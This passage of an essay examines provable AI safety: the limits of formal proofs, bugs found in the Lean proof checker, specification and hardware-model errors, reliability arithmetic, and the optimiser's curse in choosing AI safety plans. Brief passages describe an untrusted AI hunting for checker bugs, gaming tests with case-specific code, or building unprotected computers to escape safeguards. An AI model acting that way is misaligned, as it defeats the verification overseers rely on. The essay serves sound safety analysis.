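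Dalrymple and colleagues also reply that if an AI can reliably carry out complicated plans, as it does in the most worrying scenarios, then sufficiently accurate models of the world must be possible. This argument skips a step, because attack and defence need different models. An attacker only needs to understand the world well enough to make one plan work, and can adjust that plan along the way, while a verifier needs a model that covers every plan the attacker might try. The attacker's model may also be impossible for human auditors to follow.

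*On Controllability of AI* includes the more general objection that proving anything interesting about an extremely complex system is probably impossible. Defenders answer that engineers could design systems from the start so that a proof is possible, rather than try to verify arbitrary systems. Similarly, programmers often write programs that provably stop, even though no program can decide, for every other program, whether it will eventually stop. This approach works for purpose-built software, but it offers little help with existing neural networks or human bodies, which nobody designed for verification.

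Harm is also hard to specify. A program might send a remote database a series of ordinary requests that triggers an unknown bug. To prove that the program does no damage, we would need an exact description of that database and of every other system the program might reach. Proving that a program does what its owner wants is much easier than proving that it harms nothing else. Harm in biology is even harder to specify, because we have no exact description of biological systems.

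Dalrymple and colleagues accept much of this. They note that people disagree about borderline cases of harm, and that a powerful system may satisfy a measurable substitute without avoiding the harm. They reply that most other approaches to AI safety also need a formal statement of what the AI should do, and they propose conservative specifications, which forbid some harmless actions to exclude the harmful ones. Tegmark and Omohundro recommend starting with properties that are easy to state, for example that nobody can log in to a computer without valid credentials.

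These replies justify the work on cybersecurity better than they justify the original ambition. A secure computer is valuable, but it is only a small part of what people mean by safety. Rival methods also need some account of harm, but most do not promise a guarantee.

A proof can also start from false information. To predict a drug's effects, a verifier needs facts about the patient's cells that no physical law supplies. To decide whether a drone may take off, it needs the drone's location, and an attacker can feed false signals to the drone's sensors. Someone may also have planted a fault in the proof-checking hardware during manufacture. Tegmark and Omohundro mention a chip with a hidden capacitor that a rare instruction slowly charges until it gives an attacker access.

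They propose to compare several independent sensors, sign the readings cryptographically and detect any tampering with the device. They want a proof that a device detects every physically possible attack, but they list this as an unsolved problem. They also point out that if a device destroys its keys when attacked, an enemy can easily disable it.

Finally, an AI might avoid the protected systems. It could build its own computers in a remote place and use robots to make more. Defenders admit this is a serious problem. In the long term, they want every AI to run on a single proven infrastructure, and they expect the period before that exists to be the most dangerous. Tegmark and Omohundro's worldwide hardware standard requires nearly the same agreement as ARIA's gatekeeper, and Ammann no longer expects such agreement in time.

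### Cheaper proofs and the choice of what to prove

The programmes always depended on AI becoming good at finding proofs, and AI has made good progress. Tegmark and Omohundro reported that OpenAI's GPT-f proved 56.5% of MetaMath theorems in 2020 and that a system from Meta proved 82.6% two years later. By 2026 Ammann could cite work on olympiad-level formal mathematics, and an experiment in which the AI model Claude Opus 4.6 rewrote a 16,000-line biology program by itself, a job that might take a human engineer two to 17 weeks.

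The strongest sign that proofs are becoming easier to produce is probably ARIA's decision not to spend £18 million developing skills that it expected to get from commercial models anyway. But the evidence is better for mathematics than for large software systems. Ammann wrote that the effort of proving software correct has historically scaled poorly with the size of the system, and that AI "stands to change" this.

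AI can also search for certificates, mathematical objects that are hard to find but easy to check. A standard example is a Lyapunov function, a quantity similar to energy that is lowest when a system is at rest and keeps falling until the system gets there. If such a function exists, the system must settle down. Engineers can train a neural network to propose a function for a power grid, then check it with a small trusted program, so a wrong proposal only wastes time.

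Proof-checking is also harder to cheat than ordinary testing. An AI can pass a set of tests by writing code that works only on those cases. To satisfy a proof-checker, it must show that the code is correct in all cases, as Dalrymple explained in ARIA's interview.

A proof can be correct even if the specification leaves out something important. Suppose someone asks for a program that sorts a list, and specifies only that the output must be in ascending order. A program that always returns an empty list meets this specification, and an AI can prove that it does. The specification should also have required the output to contain the same items as the input. Most programmers would notice this omission, but they could easily miss a similar one in a specification for a hospital or a power grid.

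Ammann expects trust to depend increasingly on the specifications and the assumptions around them as AI takes over the search for proofs. In the title of a 2026 paper on her reading list, S. K. Lahiri calls formalising people's intentions a "grand challenge" for reliable coding. ARIA is funding tools that help people write specifications and look for unusual cases where the formal statement differs from what they meant. Users must also be able to confirm that a proof applies to the version of the system they are using.

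AI can also help write specifications, by proposing them or by finding situations in which two of them give different results. But this requires much more trust in the AI than using it to find proofs, because a small program can catch any mistake in a proof, while no such program can check whether a specification matches what people want.

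## How much confidence a proof can give

The proof about the DNA printer assumed that the chip worked and that the list of pathogens was complete. Every proof about a real machine rests on assumptions like these, so it leaves some chance of failure, which people can roughly estimate.

### Allowing for a flawed argument

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, imagined a report whose authors calculate that the chance of some catastrophe is one in a billion. That figure holds only if their argument is sound. Write X for the catastrophe and A for the soundness of the argument. The catastrophe can happen while the argument is sound or while it is flawed, and these cases exclude each other, so their probabilities add:

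P(X) = P(X and A) + P(X and not A).

P(X and A) equals P(X | A) × P(A), where P(X | A) is the chance of X if A is true. Treating the other term the same way gives

P(X) = P(X | A) P(A) + P(X | not A) P(not A).

Suppose that builders have a proof that their system's chance of failing is one in a billion. They are 99% confident of the assumptions, and they think the system would have a 50% chance of failing if an assumption were false. The risk is then

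10<sup>−9</sup> × 0.99 + 0.5 × 0.01 ≈ 0.5%,

which is five million times the figure in the proof. The table varies the first two numbers and keeps the 50%.

| Risk according to the proof | Chance that the assumptions hold | Overall risk |
|---|---|---|
| One in a billion | 99% | 0.5% |
| One in a trillion | 99% | 0.5% |
| One in a billion | 99.9% | 0.05% |
| One in a thousand | 99.9% | 0.15% |

Firmer assumptions cut the risk tenfold here, while making the proven failure probability a thousand times smaller does not reduce it. A design with a modest proven claim and firm assumptions can even be safer than one with a very strong claim and weaker assumptions.

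In their own example, Ord and colleagues supposed a one-in-a-thousand chance that the argument is flawed and a one-in-a-thousand chance of catastrophe if it is. The risk is then just over one in a million, about a thousand times the reported figure. They considered even a one-in-a-thousand chance of a flaw optimistic. One analysis of medical research estimated that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of papers if all papers were scrutinized as closely as those in top journals, and many flawed papers are never retracted.

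A flaw could also mean that the risk is lower than reported. Ord and colleagues agreed that this is true of middling figures, but a figure of one in a billion has almost no room to fall. The correction therefore barely changes the estimated risk of a plan like Nesov's. If an argument puts the chance of failure at 99%, a 1% doubt about the argument can raise that to 99.01% at most.

They also applied the method to their own paper. Even with a 90% chance that they were wrong to adjust such figures at all, a reader should raise an estimate of one in a billion to about one in ten million.

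### Two particle colliders

Physicists had to make this kind of argument before the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider opened in the United States, because some people feared that it might create "strange matter" that would convert the whole Earth. A safety analysis put the chance below two in a billion per year of operation. The argument took about 30 steps, and Ord and colleagues pointed out that a one-in-10,000 chance of error at each step gives a 0.3% chance of an error somewhere. An error in the argument would not mean that a disaster will happen, but the chance of an error is so much larger than the calculated risk that the calculation alone gives little confidence that the risk is that low.

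The argument turned out to have a flaw. It relied on the fact that cosmic rays have caused similar collisions for billions of years without destroying the Earth. In 2005, when the collider had been running for five years, Tegmark and the philosopher Nick Bostrom noticed that people could only find themselves on a planet that had survived, so the Earth's survival is weaker evidence than it seems. Their corrected estimate of the risk from accelerators was still less than one in a trillion per year.

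The safety case for the Large Hadron Collider was stronger because it rested on three arguments. Physicists first argued that any microscopic black hole would evaporate at once. If that was wrong, a black hole would probably keep its electric charge, and then cosmic rays would already have produced dangerous ones. If that was wrong too, any black hole able to consume the Earth quickly would also have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see. A catastrophe would require all three arguments to fail, which is very unlikely unless they share a mistake.

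Ord and colleagues calculated that if society would accept at most 1,000 expected deaths among 6.5 billion people, and the safety argument had only a one-in-10,000 chance of being flawed, the chance of disaster given a flaw would still have to be below 0.15%. They saw no basis for such a low figure without further argument. According to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), Michelangelo Mangano, who co-wrote the black-hole analysis, spoke of probabilities below 10<sup>−40</sup> in a talk at Oxford, but a number like that can describe the risk only if the physics is right.

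### A wrong step in the proof

In 2013 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published *Mathematical Proofs Improve But Don't Guarantee Security, Safety, and Friendliness*, in which Luke Muehlhauser, who then ran MIRI, listed several ways a proof can mislead people. One example is a digital signature scheme that cryptographers published in 2007 with a proof of its security. Two years later another group showed that the scheme was easy to break. One of the original proofs, only four pages long, contained an error that nobody had noticed.

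Nobody has good figures for how often proofs are wrong. *The Existential Risk of Math Errors* reports that Ralph Boas, while editing a journal of mathematical reviews, remarked that most new results are true but their proofs are "perhaps half the time plain wrong". Another mathematician guessed that far fewer than 1% of papers have such serious flaws. When German publishers prepared David Hilbert's collected papers, they hired Olga Taussky-Todd to correct them. Over three years, she repaired all but one of the papers without major changes to the theorems.

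If wrong proofs usually support true theorems, then P(X | not A) may be fairly low. But mathematicians mostly try to prove things they already have good reason to believe, and their intuitions come from long experience, which nobody has with superintelligent machines.

Checking a proof by computer removes most human mistakes and keeps errors from accumulating as the number of steps grows, which is why Yudkowsky wanted proofs for an AI's rewrites of its own code. People had to check the collider argument's 30 steps by hand, so errors could accumulate.

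The axioms are a smaller worry than they may seem, because many safety theorems are true as long as the axioms are consistent, as *Safety Is $\Pi_1$, Provability Is $\Sigma_1$* (2026) explains. These theorems have the form "no input ever makes this program do that". If one were false, some input would be a counterexample, which anyone could confirm by running the program. The axioms would then prove both the theorem and its negation. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, no consistent system of this strength can prove its own consistency, but mathematicians have used the standard axioms for a century without finding a contradiction.

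The checking program is a more practical concern. Lean is a programming language that also checks proofs, and a small core program called the kernel does the final check. On 22 July 2026 its developers fixed a bug that could make the kernel accept a proof of any statement, including a false one. Patrick Hulin had found it with the help of the AI model GPT-5.6 Sol. According to Lean (2026), an attacker needed to run a malicious program alongside the kernel to exploit the bug, and could already cheat in cruder ways by doing so.

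The developers fixed a worse bug six days later. According to Lean, it affected even the tool they recommend for checking proofs from people who may be dishonest. A separately written checker called nanoda lacked this bug but had another, and Ramana Kumar showed that a single false proof could exploit both. In September, Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) showed a bogus proof that Lean had marked as correct. It fit in a screenshot, while Anthropic's genuine proof was 13 million lines long. Lean's next major release fixed three more such bugs, which OpenAI had found by using AI to attack the checker.

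An honest mathematician is very unlikely to hit one of these bugs by accident, so the bugs give little reason to doubt ordinary theorems. They matter much more when an untrusted AI writes the proof, as Tegmark and Omohundro propose, because the AI might look for one. A second checker still helps, but less than against honest errors. An honest error would have to trigger a bug in both checkers by chance, while a capable attacker only needs each checker to contain some bug.

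### A wrong specification

Machine checking gives no protection if people prove the wrong statement. *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) examined IronFleet, which keeps copies of data consistent across several servers. Networks sometimes deliver the same request twice, and a server should act on it only once, particularly if the request is to move money. IronFleet's code handled this correctly. But when Fonseca and colleagues changed seven lines to disable the handling of duplicates, the altered program still passed the verifier.

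The IronFleet developers confirmed that their specification did not cover duplicate requests. They said they had known this and had not taken the property they were proving to cover them. Anyone who assumed it did would have relied on a guarantee that the proof did not provide.

AI can misstate the claim it is trying to prove and then fail to notice. *AI4SLT* (2026) describes a project that used AI agents to build a library of formal statistics. Three badly stated goals, including false bounds, survived several rounds of AI review. The agents kept restructuring their proofs, while people worked out counterexamples and saw that the statements themselves were wrong. The paper recommends that a person review every statement before anyone tries to prove it.

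### A false assumption about the hardware or the attacker

seL4 is a microkernel, the small core of an operating system that keeps other programs apart. In November 2012 its developers completed a proof, after 3.5 person-years of work, that it stops programs in separate partitions from passing information to each other through stored data. They warned that the proof might miss a leak if someone moved seL4 to a chip with extra memory registers that the kernel never reads.

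Within a month after they wrote this, Anna Lyons found such a leak on the same type of chip they had used for the proof (Murray and van Oorschot, 2018, *BP*). The chip kept a small piece of state that the kernel did not clear when it switched between programs, so one program could use it to signal to another. The proof had no error, but the developers had left that state out of their model of the chip because the kernel never used it.

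Attackers can also break assumptions that seem too obvious to write down. Proofs about software normally assume that a memory cell changes only when a program writes to it, but in a "Rowhammer" attack, a program changes cells without writing to them. Murray and van Oorschot point out that the proof is still correct about its model, and that such an attack shows only that the real machine differs from the model.

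Cryptographers met the same difficulty much earlier. Michael Rabin proved in 1979 that breaking his encryption system was as hard as factoring a large number. Ron Rivest soon noticed that an attacker could break it much more easily by tricking the user into decrypting messages the attacker had chosen, an attack that Rabin's proof did not cover.

A model can also be wrong from the start. In tests on models of games, the proof checkers in *Algebraic World Model* (2026) rejected all 12 invalid proofs but detected none of the errors researchers had deliberately put into the rules of the games. A checker compares a proof only with the rules it is given, so it cannot detect whether the real game follows them.

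### The record of verified software

If proofs did little good, testers would find about as many faults in proved code as in other code. They find far fewer.

In *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2011) tested compilers, which translate programs into instructions a computer can run. They generated random programs, translated each one with several compilers, and compared the results. Over three years they reported more than 325 bugs. Every compiler they tested crashed on some valid programs and mistranslated others without warning.

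One of the compilers, CompCert, came with a proof that most of its translation steps preserve a program's meaning. Yang and colleagues found six bugs that made it produce wrong code, all in a part the proof did not cover. They found two more bugs in its description of a chip, which omitted a limit on the size of a number, though another tool caught the resulting errors. The main developer then extended the proof to more of the compiler. After testing the new version for about six years of processor time, Yang and colleagues had found no wrong code.

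Fonseca and colleagues had a similar experience with IronFleet and two other verified systems, Verdi and Chapar. They found 16 bugs. Eleven were in the code connecting the proved program to the network and the disk, three in the verification tools and two in specifications. In more than eight months of searching, they found no mistakes in the protocols the developers had proved correct, although such protocols are notoriously hard to get right. One crash did start in code generated from a proved function, because the proof did not cover how much memory the function would need.

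In a newer case, an AI rewrote zlib, a widely used program for compressing data, in Lean and proved that decompressing a compressed file gives back the original. In April 2026, *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* reported that testing with random inputs had exposed a memory error in the runtime, the supporting software that Lean programs depend on. Some headlines made this sound like a defeat for verification. Weissenbacher (2026) replied by quoting the report's own count of zero memory errors in the program itself across 105 million runs. The same report also described a way to make the program stop responding, which the specification had not ruled out.

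Some engineers doubt that such comparisons are fair. Jones (2017) argued in a mailing-list reply about the Fonseca study, *Empirical Study on the Correctness of, Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, that the right test is which method gives the most reliable software for the same resources. Proof takes a lot of resources, and developers who put as much into testing might also do well. These studies don't settle this question, but they do show where to look for the remaining faults, since most of them were in a small amount of unproved code next to the proved part. Similarly, Murray and van Oorschot quote a developer of seL4 as saying that the proof takes 7,500 lines of code "out of the equation", so people can concentrate on whatever is left.

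### Why testing cannot reach one in a billion

A system that fails at a constant rate λ per hour has a probability of exp(−λ*t*) of running for *t* hours without failing. To be 95% confident that λ is below one in a billion, testers need a failure-free run so long that a system with that failure rate would have only a 5% chance of completing it. That takes about three billion hours, or 340,000 years on one machine. Ten thousand copies running in parallel would need 34 years, and any change to the software during that time would cast doubt on the earlier results.

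Butler and Finelli (1993) and Littlewood and Strigini (1993) showed that supporting a failure rate of one in a billion per hour by testing takes on the order of a billion hours of operation. More generally, a person who starts with almost no idea of the failure rate, and then watches a system run for *t* hours without a failure, can give only about even odds that it will last another *t* hours.

The tests also have to resemble real use, and people can't easily tell whether they do. A common measure of test coverage is the share of a program's lines that the tests run. When Yang and colleagues added 10,000 random programs to the standard tests for the compiler GCC, this share rose only from 75.1% to 75.6%. Yet random programs of that kind had exposed 79 bugs in GCC. The standard tests had already run most of the same lines, but without the unusual combinations that made GCC fail.

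Testing is more useful when it targets the assumptions behind a proof. *Keel* (2026) proves the correctness of a proof checker for small programs that run inside an operating system, then tests the checker with random inputs. According to the paper, such testing "cannot add to a proof, but it tests what the proof trusts", such as the compiler and the real memory. The same inputs exposed five bugs in a rival checker that had no proof. *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (2026) reports that similar testing of Frama-C, a tool for verifying programs, led to fifty repairs. Fonseca and colleagues built a set of tests for the parts around a proof, which detected 13 of the 16 bugs they had found.

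### The probability of perfection

A proof and a test result are hard to combine, because a proof concerns every possible input and a test result is a rate of failure. Bev Littlewood and John Rushby suggested turning the proof into a number by asking how probable it is that the software is perfect, meaning that it will never fail in use. Perfection requires more than a valid proof because, as Murray and van Oorschot explain, it also includes a judgement that the requirements are the right ones.

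Suppose experts study a proof and its assumptions and conclude that the software has a 99% chance of being perfect. Perfect software never fails, so this software has at least a 99% chance of surviving, whether people use it a thousand times or a billion times. By contrast, a system with a known failure rate of one in 10,000 uses looks reliable over a day, but it has almost no chance of surviving 100,000 uses.

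Tests can then raise the 99%. If imperfect software would fail one test in a thousand, it has less than a 0.7% chance of passing 5,000 tests in a row. After 5,000 passes, the chance that the software is imperfect falls from 1% to about 0.007%. But if the flaw would appear only once in a million tests, the same 5,000 passes leave the chance at almost exactly 1%.

Littlewood and Rushby were particularly interested in systems with two independent safeguards, such as two ways of shutting down a reactor. Say that one safeguard is complicated, and tests show that it fails once in 10,000 emergencies. The other is simple, and a proof gives it a 99% chance of being perfect. Both can fail together only if the simple one is imperfect, so the chance that an emergency defeats both is at most

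0.0001 × 0.01 = one in a million.

Engineers usually can't multiply two failure rates like this, because an emergency that is hard for one safeguard is likely to be hard for the other. Here they can, because whether the simple safeguard is perfect doesn't depend on which emergency comes. The result will still be wrong if both numbers rest on the same mistake. For example, if the designers of both safeguards misunderstood what counts as an emergency, both may fail together far more often than calculated.

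The 99% is hard to support with evidence. Murray and van Oorschot thought it unclear whether the approach could work for security, because there is little data to check such estimates against. Experts can count failures of verified software, but only for a few systems, and they have no record at all for proofs about a superintelligence. Estimating the number is still useful, even if nobody can measure it well, because people have to state how much they doubt each assumption.

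### What "provably safe" can mean

By February 2018, Murray and van Oorschot had found more than 8,300 web pages that mentioned seL4 alongside words like "unhackable" or "bug free". The seL4 project is more careful. Its *What the Proof Implies* says the system provides protection from untrusted programs "if the system is set up correctly". MIRI's staff tried to avoid the phrase "provably Friendly" because people kept taking it as a promise of complete safety.

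MIRI's summary was that a Friendly AI with a proof "might work" and one without a proof "definitely won't". The evidence supports the first claim, but the second is much too strong as a general rule, since most software has no proof and works well enough. The best unverified compiler in a large trial by Yang and colleagues mistranslated only about two random programs in a million. But its developers reached that rate by fixing bugs after people found them. MIRI's second claim therefore depends on the view that failure is final and safety is a very small target, not on anything special about proofs.

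"Provably safe" can fairly be read as "very probably safe, under assumptions that the builders have listed". The probability depends on how likely those assumptions are to be true. Suppose the builders give the proof checker a 99.9% chance of being right, the specification 95%, the model of the hardware 99% and the model of the outside world 97%. If these chances are independent, the probability that all four are right is about 91%. If a false assumption would lead to catastrophe half the time, the risk is about 4.4%, even though the proof contains no mistake. More than half of that risk comes from the specification, so the builders would gain more by having other people examine it than by making the proof stronger.

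## A known one per cent and a guessed one per cent

Builders may base their 99.9% confidence in their proof checker on years of testing, while their 95% confidence in their specification may be little more than a guess. Once the two numbers are combined, the result does not show which one was better supported. Nesov's claim about the 1% plan depends on this difference, because he was talking about a chance of success that the builders know they have.

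Nesov had to repeat the point about three years later, after a reader called thomblake suggested adding Nesov's comment under *The Magnitude of His Own Folly* to a list of frequently asked questions. Nesov explained that he had italicized "know" to rule out the reading "maybe it'll work, dunno". thomblake agreed, and added that even a mathematical proof gives people only N% confidence, for some N. A carefully considered 1% design therefore still counts as a Friendly AI, since the default is "?".

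Nobody can compare an unknown chance with a baseline chance of 0.1%. Builders still have to decide whether to launch, so they are likely to guess a number, and 1% is tempting because it sounds modest. Yudkowsky's essay describes people who reasoned this way without giving a number. They said "I do not know it cannot work", and when he tried to explain how small the target was, they asked how he could be so sure they wouldn't win the lottery.

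### When the difference matters

Suppose one team has narrowed its design down to 100 versions. The team knows that exactly one version is safe but cannot tell which, so its chance of success is 1%. A second team thinks there is a 10% chance that its theory is right. If the theory is right, the team's design has a 10% chance of success, and otherwise it will fail. This team's chance of success is also 1%.

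If somebody must launch one of the two designs today, it makes no difference which. If there is time to test the second team's theory, it makes a large one. One time in ten the test will confirm the theory, and people can launch a design with a 10% chance. The other nine times they can fall back on the first team's design. Their overall chance is then

0.1 × 10% + 0.9 × 1% = 1.9%,

nearly double what either design offers alone. An uncertain 1% can therefore be worth more than a firm one, as long as people can still learn something before they act.

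Both teams have reasons for their figure. Nesov was objecting to builders who have no reasons for theirs and arrive at 1% because they cannot see why their plan would fail, so the figure mostly reflects how little they have thought about the plan.

### The lottery ticket and the key

Nesov wrote that anyone can write down a winning lottery combination in five seconds, but nobody can expect to guess it. In a lottery where players pick six numbers out of 49, a ticket has about one chance in 14 million of matching all six. The winning combination is as short and simple as any other. Similarly, a safe design might be quite simple, but people would still need to understand the problem to find it.

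Each missing bit of his 150-bit key can be 0 or 1, so someone who has 100 bits and guesses the other 50 at random succeeds with a probability of 2<sup>−50</sup>, about one in 1.1 quadrillion. Finding ten more bits at the last minute would make success 1,024 times more likely, but the probability would be only 2<sup>−40</sup>, about one in 1.1 trillion, and the person would still almost certainly fail.

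The ten bits are useless only because there is a single guess. Real codebreakers can usually try again, and ten bits then save them a lot of time. A computer that tries a billion keys per second would need up to 13 days to try 2<sup>50</sup> keys, but only about 18 minutes to try 2<sup>40</sup>. Nesov's comparison therefore assumes that a failed launch is final.

The comparison with a key also assumes that there is only one key. If 11 trillion of the 1.1 quadrillion remaining combinations opened the lock, a blind guess would have a 1% chance. Legg, who hoped to make the first powerful machine safer by ordinary care, was in effect assuming that many different designs would work. The comparison illustrates Nesov's view that the target is tiny, but it isn't evidence for that view.

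### Why a known 1% would be strange

A person has about a 1% chance of success with this key only if they are missing six or seven bits. They could know any number of bits from 0 to 150, and only six of those 151 cases, the ones with one to six bits missing, give a chance between 1% and 99%. A person who knows all the bits is certain to succeed, and in the other 144 cases failure is almost certain.

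Nesov remarked that a solution with a known 1% chance would be a very strange situation. He probably meant that a method that has found 144 bits is likely to find the last six. He expected unforeseen events in the real world to lower even a well-understood solution's chance somewhat, but to leave it closer to 99% than to 1%. To him, provability meant "knowing what you are doing -- like, at all", which he did not consider an excessive standard.

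A deadline could still leave builders in the narrow range in between, as it would for the team with 100 versions of its design if a rival were about to launch something worse. It also matters who has to be convinced. Lara Foster, a commenter in 2008, asked how Yudkowsky would ever be sure that the ground was safe. She wanted to know which experts could check his work if he considered himself above them all, and how he could tell that they were not yes-men.

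Drug development shows that Nesov's remark is not true of every field. Roughly one in ten drugs that enter human trials wins approval, and most published estimates lie between about 8% and 14%. The rate is much lower for some diseases. From 2002 to 2012, developers tested 244 compounds against Alzheimer's disease and won approval for one. Developers know a great deal about biology and can estimate their odds fairly well, yet those odds have stayed low for decades.

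But drug developers know these odds from counting failures. Nobody could have worked out the figure of one in ten by studying a single molecule. The figure describes drugs in general, and a company applies it to a new drug because it expects the new drug to resemble earlier ones. The builders of the first superintelligence would have no earlier attempts to count. They could use the success rate of other first attempts, such as the maiden flights of new rockets, but the rate would depend on which attempts they considered similar. So they could not know their chance of success in the way drug developers do. They would have to rely on understanding, and in that case Nesov's remark is more plausible.

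### Plans that look 40% likely to work

Yudkowsky argued that moderate guesses are usually worth nothing. In his 2013 reply to Sotala and his co-author, he explained why people come to believe in a 40% chance of success that does not exist. He compared their understanding to a blurry map on which many blocked routes look open. He thought the low standard kept the map blurry, because people who are satisfied with 40% stop before they have examined the problem closely enough to discover that their real chance of doom is nearly 100%.

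In 2022, when he had become very pessimistic about humanity's prospects, he put numbers on this. If a scheme definitely seemed like it should work in theory, he thought it might have a 50% chance in practice. If it seemed to have a 40% chance, he thought it had none. His reasons were that building an AGI is an unprecedented experiment, that people cannot fully test the system beforehand, that the target is small, and that some of the forces at work are intelligent and push against the designers. He expected it to be like rocketry or computer security, but worse.

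The two figures are consistent if the adjustment for unforeseen trouble applies to the odds, meaning the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. If it simply halved the chance of success, as it does for a scheme that looks certain, 40% would fall to 20%, not to zero. If "definitely" means 99%, the odds are 99 to 1, and Yudkowsky has to divide them by 99 to get even odds. A 40% chance means odds of 2 to 3, and dividing these by 99 gives 2 to 297, or about 0.7%.

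Dividing the odds by 99 is right if people start with odds 99 times too high, before they look at the details of any scheme. Under Bayes' rule, the evidence multiplies the starting odds, so the final odds are also 99 times too high. Halving the probability would be right if every scheme faced one unforeseen obstacle and had an even chance of getting past it. Yudkowsky's figures are consistent with each other, but they are guesses, and he gave no measurement that could be used to judge which assumption is closer to the truth.

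### The optimiser's curse

A statistical effect could produce the pattern he described. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) shows that when people estimate the value of several options and choose the one with the highest estimate, that option will on average turn out worse than estimated, even if each estimate is right on average. This happens because the highest estimate is probably too high. *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* (2019) gives the example of supermarket queues, which tend to move more slowly than the people who picked them expected.

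The proof is short. Compare the option that looks best with the one that really is best:

1. The option that looks best has an estimate at least as high as the estimate for the one that really is best.
2. On average, the estimate for the option that really is best equals its true value.
3. That true value is at least as high as the true value of the option that looks best.

So on average the highest estimate is at least as high as its option's true value. Ben-Haim's *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer’s Curse* (2019) gives this proof in symbols.

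The error grows with the number of options. Smith and Winkler calculated that if three options are equally good and the errors in their estimates are independent and follow a bell curve, the highest estimate will be too high by 0.85 standard deviations on average. With ten options, it will be too high by 1.54 standard deviations.

Now apply this to plans for a safe superintelligence. Imagine 20 schemes that each have a true 1% chance of success. People estimate each scheme's log odds, the logarithm of *p*/(1 − *p*), where *p* is the probability. With natural logarithms, the log odds of 1% are about −4.6. Suppose that the estimates are right on average but have a standard deviation of 2, so that about two-thirds of them fall between 0.14% and 7%. The highest of the 20 will be about 1.87 standard deviations too high on average, which gives log odds of

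−4.6 + 1.87 × 2 ≈ −0.86,

or a probability of about 30%. In roughly three such searches out of ten, the best-looking scheme will appear to have at least a 40% chance. The table shows how the illusion grows with the number of schemes.

| Schemes considered, each with a true chance of 1% | Average error of the highest estimate, in standard deviations | Apparent chance of the best-looking scheme |
|---|---|---|
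| 1 | 0 | 1% |
| 2 | 0.56 | 3% |
| 5 | 1.16 | 9% |
| 10 | 1.54 | 18% |
| 20 | 1.87 | 30% |
| 100 | 2.51 | 60% |

The standard deviation of 2 is invented but not extreme for this field. Sotala and Yudkowsky disagreed by more than that about heuristic safety. A community in which many people propose schemes and only the most promising get attention will produce the same result, even if nobody is careless or biased.

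The statistician Andrew Gelman, who worked on the same problem independently, stresses in *The optimizer’s curse* (2026) that people under the curse overestimate what they will get but do not necessarily choose badly. In the example, the best-looking scheme is as good as any other. Whether the error does harm depends on what people do with the 30%. If the baseline chance is 0.1%, as in Nesov's case, launching is still right, because the true 1% is ten times better. If the baseline chance is 5%, people who believe the 30% will launch and cut humanity's chance of success from 5% to 1%.

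Gelman's paper dealt with many separate choices, each between two options. Averaging over the choices does not remove the error, because the error is in the same direction every time. A plan for a superintelligence involves many such choices, and its designers will usually have picked the option that looked better.

### When the curse is weaker

The example is close to a worst case, because the schemes are all equally good. If some are much better than others, the one that looks best is more likely to be the best, and the average error shrinks. It shrinks more slowly than Smith and Winkler first reported, because their simulation contained a mistake, which they later corrected (Smith and Winkler, 2007). For three options whose true values are one standard deviation apart, the corrected average error is 0.54 standard deviations instead of 0.22. With a gap of two standard deviations, it is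 0.21 instead of 0.05.

Shared errors also weaken the curse. If people are equally likely to overrate or underrate each of two options, and the errors are independent, there is a 75% chance that they overrate at least one, and they will probably choose it. If they always overrate or underrate both together, the chance is 50%, and choosing the higher estimate adds no error. Estimates for AI safety schemes probably share much of their error, since they all depend on how fast an AGI would improve and how long people could keep correcting it. If three-quarters of the variance in the example came from shared errors, the best of the 20 schemes would typically look about 6% likely to work instead of 30%. But a shared error can be large, and comparing the schemes would not reveal it.

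The estimates in the examples so far were all equally reliable. When their reliability varies, the curse can lead people to the wrong choice. A commenter on Luke Muehlhauser's *The Optimizer’s Curse and How to Beat It* (2011) imagined ten boxes of gold coins, each labelled with an estimate of its contents. One box had a nearly exact label of 50. The commenter used a random number generator to produce very unreliable labels for the other nine, the highest of which was 60. Those nine boxes all held 45 coins, so anyone who picked the one marked 60 would have got about five fewer coins than the box marked 50 held. Builders could make the same mistake by passing over a well-understood plan for one with a higher but much vaguer estimate. This example supports Nesov's insistence on "know" better than anything in his own comment.

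### The correction and the starting assumption

Smith and Winkler recommended treating each estimate as a noisy measurement and using Bayes' rule to combine it with a prior, which is what people believed about such options before making the estimate. This pulls high estimates down. Muehlhauser presented the method as a straightforward solution and used it to defend Karnofsky's scepticism about calculations that gave work on AI risk an astronomical expected value.

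For bell-shaped errors, the corrected log odds are

*c* + [*s*<sup>2</sup> / (*s*<sup>2</sup> + 4)] × (estimate − *c*),

where *c* is the typical log odds of such schemes, *s* is how much the schemes really vary, and 4 is the square of the standard deviation of the errors. The table applies this to a scheme that looks 40% likely to work. "Little" means *s* = 1 and "a great deal" means *s* = 4.

| Typical chance of such schemes | How much they vary | Corrected chance of a scheme that looks 40% likely |
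|---|---|---|
| 20% | Little | 23% |
| 1% | A great deal | 22% |
| 1% | Little | 2.3% |
| 0.01% | Little | 0.06% |

Someone who shares Yudkowsky's belief that nearly all schemes are hopeless will get roughly his answer, while someone who thinks schemes usually have a fair chance, or that good ones are rare but do exist, will keep more than half of the 40%. The correction is valid in every row, but it doesn't determine which row applies, and that is what the two sides disagree about.

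One reader of Muehlhauser's post did not see how to choose a prior for questions like these, and suggested using the rule that longer chains of reasoning are more likely to contain a mistake. Another objected that the correction only produces new estimates, which could also be wrong.

Ben-Haim asks where the probabilities are supposed to come from, and proposes a method that needs no prior. People first decide how good a result they need. Then, for each option, they divide the margin between the estimate and that requirement by the typical size of the error. Suppose one plan has an estimated chance of 1% with a typical error of 0.5 in log odds, and another has an estimated chance of 30% with a typical error of 2. If a plan only has to beat a baseline chance of 0.1%, the first estimate can be wrong by 4.6 times its typical error and the plan will still be good enough, while the second can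 be wrong by only 3 times. The better-understood plan is therefore the safer choice, although its estimate is much lower. If a plan has to beat 5%, the first estimate is already too low, and only the second plan has any margin.

The method suits Nesov's case, where almost anything is better than the alternative. But the typical errors of 0.5 and 2 are also judgements. Someone overconfident in a plan will probably also be overconfident about the size of the error.

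### Whether zero is better supported than 40%

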